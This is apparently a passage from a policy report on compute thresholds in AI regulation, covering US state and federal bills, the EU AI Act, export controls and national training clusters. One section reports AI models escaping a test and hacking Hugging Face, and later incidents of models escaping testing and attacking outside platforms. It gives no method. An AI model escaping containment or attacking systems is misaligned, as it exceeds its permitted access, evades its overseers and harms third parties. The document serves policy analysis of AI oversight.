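Only the legislature can change California's threshold, though from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must advise it each year on whether the definitions still make sense. A committee analysis from the California Legislature (2025) shows that an earlier draft would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by rule. Lawmakers dropped that provision, so an outdated threshold can remain in force until they pass a new bill.

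New York and Illinois have both passed laws inspired by California's (Ziosi 2026, *Trust but Verify*). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires companies with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and also covered some models distilled from larger ones, but lawmakers later rewrote it to resemble California's law. Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits from 2028. Neither law is in effect yet, so it is too early to tell which models they will cover or miss in practice.

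### The hack that California's law did not cover

In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

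McCandlish argues that relying on the compute threshold alone left the incident outside SB 53. But an incident can also fall outside the law because it does too little harm. The law counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured. It also counts harm on a catastrophic scale, and cases where a model deceives its own developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. A break-in that damages only computers would usually meet none of these criteria, whatever the model's size. A lower compute threshold would therefore cover more models but not necessarily more incidents of this kind.

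Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws in September. The resulting report came out in November, after dozens of incidents in which models escaped testing and attacked outside platforms. It recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development and state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The baseline standards would also cover companies that never reach 10^26 FLOP. The report's proposals are still only recommendations, though governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, as Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports.

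### Which national clusters could reach a threshold

A cluster crosses a threshold only if a single training run on it lasts long enough. The table shows how long that takes at 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, assuming the whole cluster trains one model.

| Cluster | H100-class chips | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jean Zay, France | 1,456 | 200 days | 5.4 years |
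| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 | 53 days | 1.5 years |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 | 27 days | 9 months |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 | 12 days | 4 months |
| Japan's planned system | Equal to 70,000 or more | 4 days | 6 weeks |

In an ordinary run of two to four months, only Japan's planned system would clearly pass California's threshold of 10^26, though JUPITER would come close. The other three could train at full capacity without coming near it. A threshold above a fixed-size cluster's compute budget will never apply to the cluster's models, however capable they become.

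More of these clusters could train a model past the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but few national projects have used enough of a machine's capacity to do so. The Apertus training run on Alps used only about two-thirds of that much compute.

### Would the law apply to a government's own project?

Under the AI Act, a provider can be a company, a public authority or any other body, whether or not it is based in Europe or charges for its model. A government that trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and offered it to the European public would have the same duties as OpenAI.

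A government that uses its model only internally mostly avoids the EU AI Act's duties, which fall on providers that place a model on the EU market. The Act does not cover research, testing or development before that point, or models built and used solely for scientific research. It also excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them, and national security remains the responsibility of each member state.

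The word "exclusively" narrows these exclusions, so if a defence ministry lent its system to hospitals or the police, that use would fall under the Act. But a ministry that wanted to avoid oversight could easily keep the system for itself, and it would have the least reason to share the most dangerous uses. The European Union's 2026 amendments left the exclusions alone, changing the Act's scope only for certain high-risk products and for its relationship with data protection law.

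A foreign state is even harder to bind. Kumar and Manning note that neither EU nor US rules would apply to a model trained and offered only in another country. International law also generally protects a state from being tried in another state's courts for its acts as a government, but often not for its commercial acts. A state company that sold access to a model in California could therefore be sued there, while a military laboratory that trained a model at home would not be.

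California's heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue. This test exempts small companies, which makes sense for a law about business. But it would probably also exempt a large public programme, even one without immunity, because a state laboratory may spend billions and sell nothing.

Domestic thresholds therefore constrain a national cluster mainly when its government chooses to follow them, or when a company trains there and sells the result. A treaty could bind the state itself, but no treaty with a compute threshold is in force. Until one is, the danger Barnett describes, that a cluster could train a catastrophic model without crossing a threshold, exists in many countries even without efficiency gains, because no threshold applies to the government.

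### Export rules limit chips, not training

Export rules can restrain a foreign government without its consent because they bind the company that sells the chips, and the government can't train AI on chips it doesn't receive. Reporting laws don't have this effect, because a government can ignore another country's reporting law without consequence.

These rules measure hardware instead of training runs. Those that the United States adopted in October 2023 rate a chip by its total processing performance:

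total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, which gives it a rating of about 15,800. Chips rated 4,800 or higher needed a licence for sale to China. Washington has since changed which chips Chinese companies may buy, but the rating measures only a chip's speed, not what the buyer will train, for how long or with what methods.

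A limit on the number of chips has the same gap. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have limited most countries to importing the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s each by the end of 2027, with exceptions for approved operators. It also put controls on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, so the quotas never took effect.

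A country with 50,000 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If training compute requirements fell threefold each year, the same amount of compute would achieve after three years what previously took 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP, so the quota would become outdated as quickly as a threshold in FLOP.

Export limits do have some advantages over such thresholds. They restrict not only the final training run but also experiments and the number of copies of a model a government can run. They also don't require anyone to count the operations in a secret project. A complete embargo would stop the owner from replacing failed chips, so the cluster would slowly shrink.

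But at the threefold rate, a government left with a tenth of the chips it wanted would reach any given capability only about two years later. Even that delay depends on no other country supplying the missing chips, and China's new Sugon machines use Chinese chips. A rule on future sales also doesn't affect existing clusters.

Export controls can still keep a rival behind, which is usually their aim, but they only delay a danger that begins at a fixed level of capability.

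## Whether to lower, raise, index or replace a threshold

People who think a fixed threshold is out of date often disagree about whether to lower or raise it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, give reasons for both. Better algorithms let developers train more capable models below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it. It might need to be raised because regulators may learn that models just above it pose little risk, and because as training gets cheaper, the rules start to cover developers who can't easily afford to comply. The right threshold also depends on factors outside AI development, such as how many people want to misuse a model and how well a society could cope with an attack.

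### How far a threshold would have to fall

Barnett sees no alternative to lowering the line for governments that want to limit training by compute. To hold the capability at the line constant, they would need

threshold after t years = original threshold / g^t

where g is the yearly fall in the compute requirement. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP on 30 October 2023, and President Trump later revoked it. If the order had survived and kept pace with better methods, its threshold would now be far lower. The table also gives the number of H100s that could reach the new threshold in 90 days at 40% utilization. In 2023, that number was about 32,000.

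| Yearly fall | Threshold in December 2026 | H100s needed | Threshold in December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 2.5 × 10^25 | 8,000 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 10× | 7.9 × 10^22 | 25 | 7.9 × 10^20 |
| 16× | 1.9 × 10^22 | 6 | 7.2 × 10^19 |

If the threshold had been lowered by a factor of three each year, it would already cover the Swiss model Apertus, which took about twice as much compute as the lowered threshold. At a factor of ten, the threshold would now be below the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and four ordinary servers could cross it.

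A low threshold also covers many models that are not dangerous. It has to be based on how much compute the most efficient developers need, but other developers may need dozens of times more for the same result, and the law would apply the same threshold to all of them. If the largest training run uses 10^27 FLOP, the rough formula for counting models gives about 15 new models a year above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and about 38 above 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The second figure is probably much too low, because the database behind the formula leaves out most small models.

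Lawmakers could write a yearly reduction into the law so that nobody has to vote on each change. But they would have to choose the yearly factor g in advance, and any error would compound. If they chose 3 and the true rate was 10, the threshold would be about 400 times too high after five years. The reverse error would leave it about 400 times too low.

A threshold that falls over time also keeps any error in its starting value. No model had been trained with 10^26 FLOP when that threshold was set in October 2023, so nobody could have tested whether models became dangerous at that level.

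Still, lowering the threshold suits a cluster of fixed size better than any other change to the number, because the threshold falls to a level the cluster can reach. If the threshold had started at 10^26 operations in October 2023 and fallen at the threefold rate, the example cluster of 5,000 chips could have reached it by the middle of 2025. The difficulty is verification, because outsiders can't tell from a building full of chips whether a run stopped at 3 × 10^24 operations or went on to 10^25.

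### A treaty that starts low

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts with a much lower limit than any law now in force. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring for those above 10^22. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. A technical body set up under the treaty could revise the limits as methods improve, so member states wouldn't have to renegotiate the agreement.

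The two kinds of limit support each other. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so an unmonitored owner could hardly break the ban. The example cluster could do it in less than six days. Annual inspections would therefore be too infrequent for a national cluster, so the treaty relies on continuous monitoring.

According to Barnett, states that did not trust the monitoring equipment could show each other everything that runs on their chips. As a last resort, they could switch off or disconnect the chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. That would show whether a national cluster was complying, but it would also stop everything else the cluster does.

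If training compute requirements fell threefold a year, the limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall, from 16 to about five after one year and two after two years, to keep the same capability out of reach. This is the main reason the draft also restricts research. The technical body would have little to revise if the restrictions worked, but it would soon be regulating individual chips if they failed.

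### The dispute over 10^25 FLOP

American lawmakers are considering a smaller reduction. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft classifies models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, which is the same threshold as the EU's and a tenth of California's.

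David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, immediately objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, though he thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. On 30 November, he added that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so the rule might protect Anthropic and its largest rivals from competition.

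Sacks has a point that startups could eventually reach the threshold. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, which would cost $21 million at $3 an hour, roughly the rate for nanochat's training. If hardware keeps getting 1.4 times cheaper each year, the same run will cost under $8 million in three years, which a well-funded startup could pay. But much of this objection disappears if the duties apply only to developers above a certain size, no matter how low the compute threshold is.

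The comparison with 10^27 is less convincing, since McCandlish's disclosure showed that some frontier models of 2026 used less than a tenth of that compute. A threshold of 10^25 would probably have covered more of them, but Anthropic has not published the figures needed to tell how many.

A threshold's size may matter less than the consequences of crossing it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill with a threshold ten times higher. He argues that Anthropic's bill might even make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

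A government with 5,000 chips could easily avoid a threshold of 10^25 FLOP by stopping each run just short of it, at about 60% of what the cluster can do in 90 days. If training compute requirements fall threefold a year, this would delay any given capability by only about five months.

### The European case for raising the line

In Europe, by contrast, the pressure has mostly been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany pushed for a threshold above 10^25 FLOP to ease the burden on their own companies. Their best argument is that many models now exceed 10^25 FLOP without being among the most capable, so European firms trying to catch up must do the same paperwork as market leaders.

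Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. Providers can already argue that a model above the threshold should be exempt from the extra duties, so a new mechanism would presumably make this easier or more predictable. Rebuttal reduces the harm from setting the threshold too low, because the provider has to produce the evidence and the regulator doesn't have to find every dangerous model below a higher threshold.

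The European Commission has moved slowly. It planned to brief member states on an update at a meeting on 18 September 2025 and wanted to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of EU digital rules. By April 2026 it had not committed to a change, and Bertuzzi called the threshold an early test of whether adaptable rules can also be predictable. Predictability matters because a company planning a training run a year ahead wants to know whether the run will be covered.

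Better methods already weaken a fixed threshold, and raising it would add to that effect. Moving the EU's threshold to 10^26 would immediately weaken it by as much as better methods would in about two years if they improve threefold a year, or in one year if they improve tenfold. It would also leave most of Europe's public machines outside the rules, with JUPITER the only likely exception among those compared earlier.

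The July 2026 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation but not lower it. Oddly, the bill told the official to take into account advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are the main reason to lower the threshold. The official could have treated them only as a reason to leave the threshold unchanged.

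The same version also barred states from adding their own duties on catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). California therefore could not have made up for a federal threshold that was too high. The revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws.

### Indexing the line to the largest run

A frontier-connected threshold covers every model whose training compute is within some factor, usually ten, of the largest training run so far. Its advantage is that it gives the regulator a steady workload. Kumar and Manning forecast that it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35.

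The number stays stable because developers have divided their compute among models of different sizes in much the same way each year. Each year from 2017 to 2023, models ten times as large received between about 8 and 13 times as much compute in total. As long as this continues, total compute can grow without changing the number of models near the top, which depends on how concentrated the industry is. If the largest run takes half of all the compute used to train released models, at most two developers can work at that scale, compared with at most 20 if it takes 5%. This share has varied a lot. GPT-3 took 46% of the compute that the database records for 2020, while the largest model of 2022 took 15%.

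This approach makes sense if Pilz and colleagues are right that the largest developers will encounter each new danger first. A regulator with enough staff to examine 15 models a year would always examine 15 of the largest models.

But the line rises with the largest run, and better methods also raise the capability available below it. Suppose the largest run grows fivefold a year and training becomes three times as efficient each year. The effective compute allowed below the line then grows 15-fold a year. If the line starts at 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026, it will be at 1.25 × 10^28 three years later. A developer just below it could then, without any required regulatory review, train a model equivalent to one that would take 3.4 × 10^29 FLOP with today's methods, more than 300 times the largest run of 2026.

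Indexing therefore does the most to exempt a cluster that never grows. JUPITER can perform at most 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, which is already below a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run, if that run used 10^27 FLOP. At the end of 2029, JUPITER could train a model that would take 2 × 10^27 FLOP to train today, twice the compute of the largest run of 2026, but its 90-day limit would be less than a hundredth of the threshold. Japan's planned system would be large enough to exceed the threshold now, but perhaps for only another six months.

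Indexing also requires everyone to know the size of the largest run, which companies prefer to keep secret. A law could make them report it to the regulator, but a foreign military laboratory would report nothing. One wasteful company can also raise the threshold for everyone. If xAI uses three times as much compute as Anthropic for a model of similar ability, the threshold triples even though the best models are hardly more capable.

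### Using the threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler regard training compute as a crude proxy for risk and would use it only as an initial filter. A model that exceeds the threshold would come to the regulator's attention, and its developer would have to test it for dangerous capabilities. The results would determine what precautions the developer must take. Regulators could require some precautions earlier, as long as they could drop them if the model turned out to be harmless.

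If a threshold serves as a filter, setting it somewhat too low does less harm, because crossing it leads to a notice and some tests. That makes it easier to keep the threshold low while methods improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law journal, also recommends a filter, with a built-in way to update the number. It adds that courts could use training compute even without a threshold, for instance as evidence that a developer should have foreseen the harm its model caused.

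Compute is known in advance, whereas capability tests need a finished model. The company renting out the chips can also confirm compute use without learning how the model works. Effective compute would track capability more closely than raw compute does, but it requires measuring how efficient each developer's methods are. Heim and Koessler consider this much harder than measuring raw compute, and the wide disagreement over how fast methods improve on average supports their view.

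Their recommendation to count only pre-training is now outdated. They made it partly because later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and 14% in the largest typical case they knew of, but reasoning training can take much more. If only pre-training counted, a developer that split its operations equally between pre-training and reinforcement learning could use twice as much compute as the threshold allows. The EU, California and the FRONTIER Act all count these later stages.

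Capability tests have a great advantage for a fixed-size cluster because their results don't depend on how much compute the model took to train, so they work as well in the cluster's tenth year as in its first. But outsiders need the model itself to run the tests, and a government could refuse to hand it over or hand over a weaker one. If the government also provides the compute, it can't independently confirm the size of the training run.

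Even an honestly conducted capability test may come too late, because it can only detect a dangerous model that already exists. Such tests are therefore worth adding to the rules for companies that want to sell their models, but they are a poor substitute for controls on training when a state has reason to conceal its models.

### Regulating developers by size and spending

Powerful AI products now combine several models with other software, and their abilities also depend on how much compute they use while running. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concludes that a model's characteristics are a poor basis for regulation. It also doubts that letting an agency update the thresholds would solve the problem, because updating them may be difficult. The alternative is to regulate the developer. A company that spends billions on AI is probably near the frontier however much compute its latest model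 took to train, and its accounts are easier to audit than its training methods.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act combines both approaches in three tiers. The amounts cover a developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
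| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety framework and yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

The sponsors argue that tying coverage to heavy investment spares small innovators unnecessary red tape, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that the top tier contains roughly five companies. It also praises the bill for closing a loophole in an earlier draft, which based coverage only on revenue. Under that draft, a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could have trained frontier models without having any duties.

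The loophole is only partly closed. A laboratory without revenue now has the duties of the lowest tier, but the higher tiers apply only to companies that meet both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold. A laboratory without revenue could therefore spend $20 billion on AI and still not have to publish a safety framework. Requiring companies to meet only one of the two thresholds would fix this, but could also cover large companies that sell a lot and do little frontier work.

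A revenue test would probably exempt a state laboratory, as California's does, and a spending test works little better. Renting 5,000 H100s for three years at $3 an hour each would cost about $400 million, so the chip costs of a cluster that size would be well below the $1 billion threshold even if it ran constantly. The test also counts only the last 36 months of spending, so it is better at covering developers who keep buying chips than a government that bought a fixed-size cluster and stopped. Three years after the purchase, the price of the chips drops out of the calculation, even though better methods have by then made them far more useful.

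The bill also wasn't written for governments. It defines a foundation model as one that someone offers or uses in interstate or foreign commerce, so a military model that never left its laboratory would probably not be covered. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

### What the newer bills would change

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI: the revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies to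 test models even before internal use.

Such powers make the definition of a covered model more important, because a model outside it also avoids the licence or the evaluators. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes SAFE's target as frontier AI but does not define the term. Jacobs promises that the law will adapt as the technology changes. If it relies on a compute threshold, regulators would need to be able to lower the threshold as well as raise it.

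SAFE also contains an idea that could partly replace a threshold. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or how much it puts into developing new models. A limit on capability growth would cover progress from better algorithms, which a compute threshold does not. But capability growth is much harder to measure than compute, since regulators would need a scale on which a year's growth means the same thing for every model.

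Hashim and colleagues point out that most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once. In 18 months, the compute needed for a given capability falls about fivefold at the threefold rate and more than 30-fold at the tenfold rate. Any threshold written into the text would therefore be well out of date when it took effect, unless the regulator could change it before then.

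None of the three would do much about another country's cluster, which Commerce Department inspectors could not enter without that government's consent.

### Counting chips instead of operations

Governments could also set a threshold for the cluster itself. Heim and Koessler note that Biden's executive order did this alongside its threshold for models, by requiring reports on clusters above a certain speed. That speed was 10^20 operations per second, or about what 100,000 H100s can do at 16-bit precision. None of the national clusters compared earlier comes near it, and even Japan's planned system might fall short.

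A threshold on chip count applies regardless of what the owner trains or admits to having trained. Outsiders can look for a large building with a large power supply, and inspectors can count the chips inside. The cluster stays covered as long as it keeps its hardware, unless someone raises the threshold. A chip count therefore suits a fixed-size national cluster better than a threshold on the size of individual training runs.

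Having a large cluster is weak evidence of danger. Most public machines are used for work on weather, medicine and physics, but their operators would have to accept monitoring because of what the machines could do. Inspectors would also need to see how the chips are used, since counting them alone cannot stop a dangerous training run.

The threshold still has to fall as methods improve. At the threefold rate, 1,100 chips can now do the work that took 32,000 in 2023. Scher and colleagues become unsure that inspectors could find a hidden site at around that size. At the tenfold rate, a government would need only 25 chips, which it could keep in an ordinary office.
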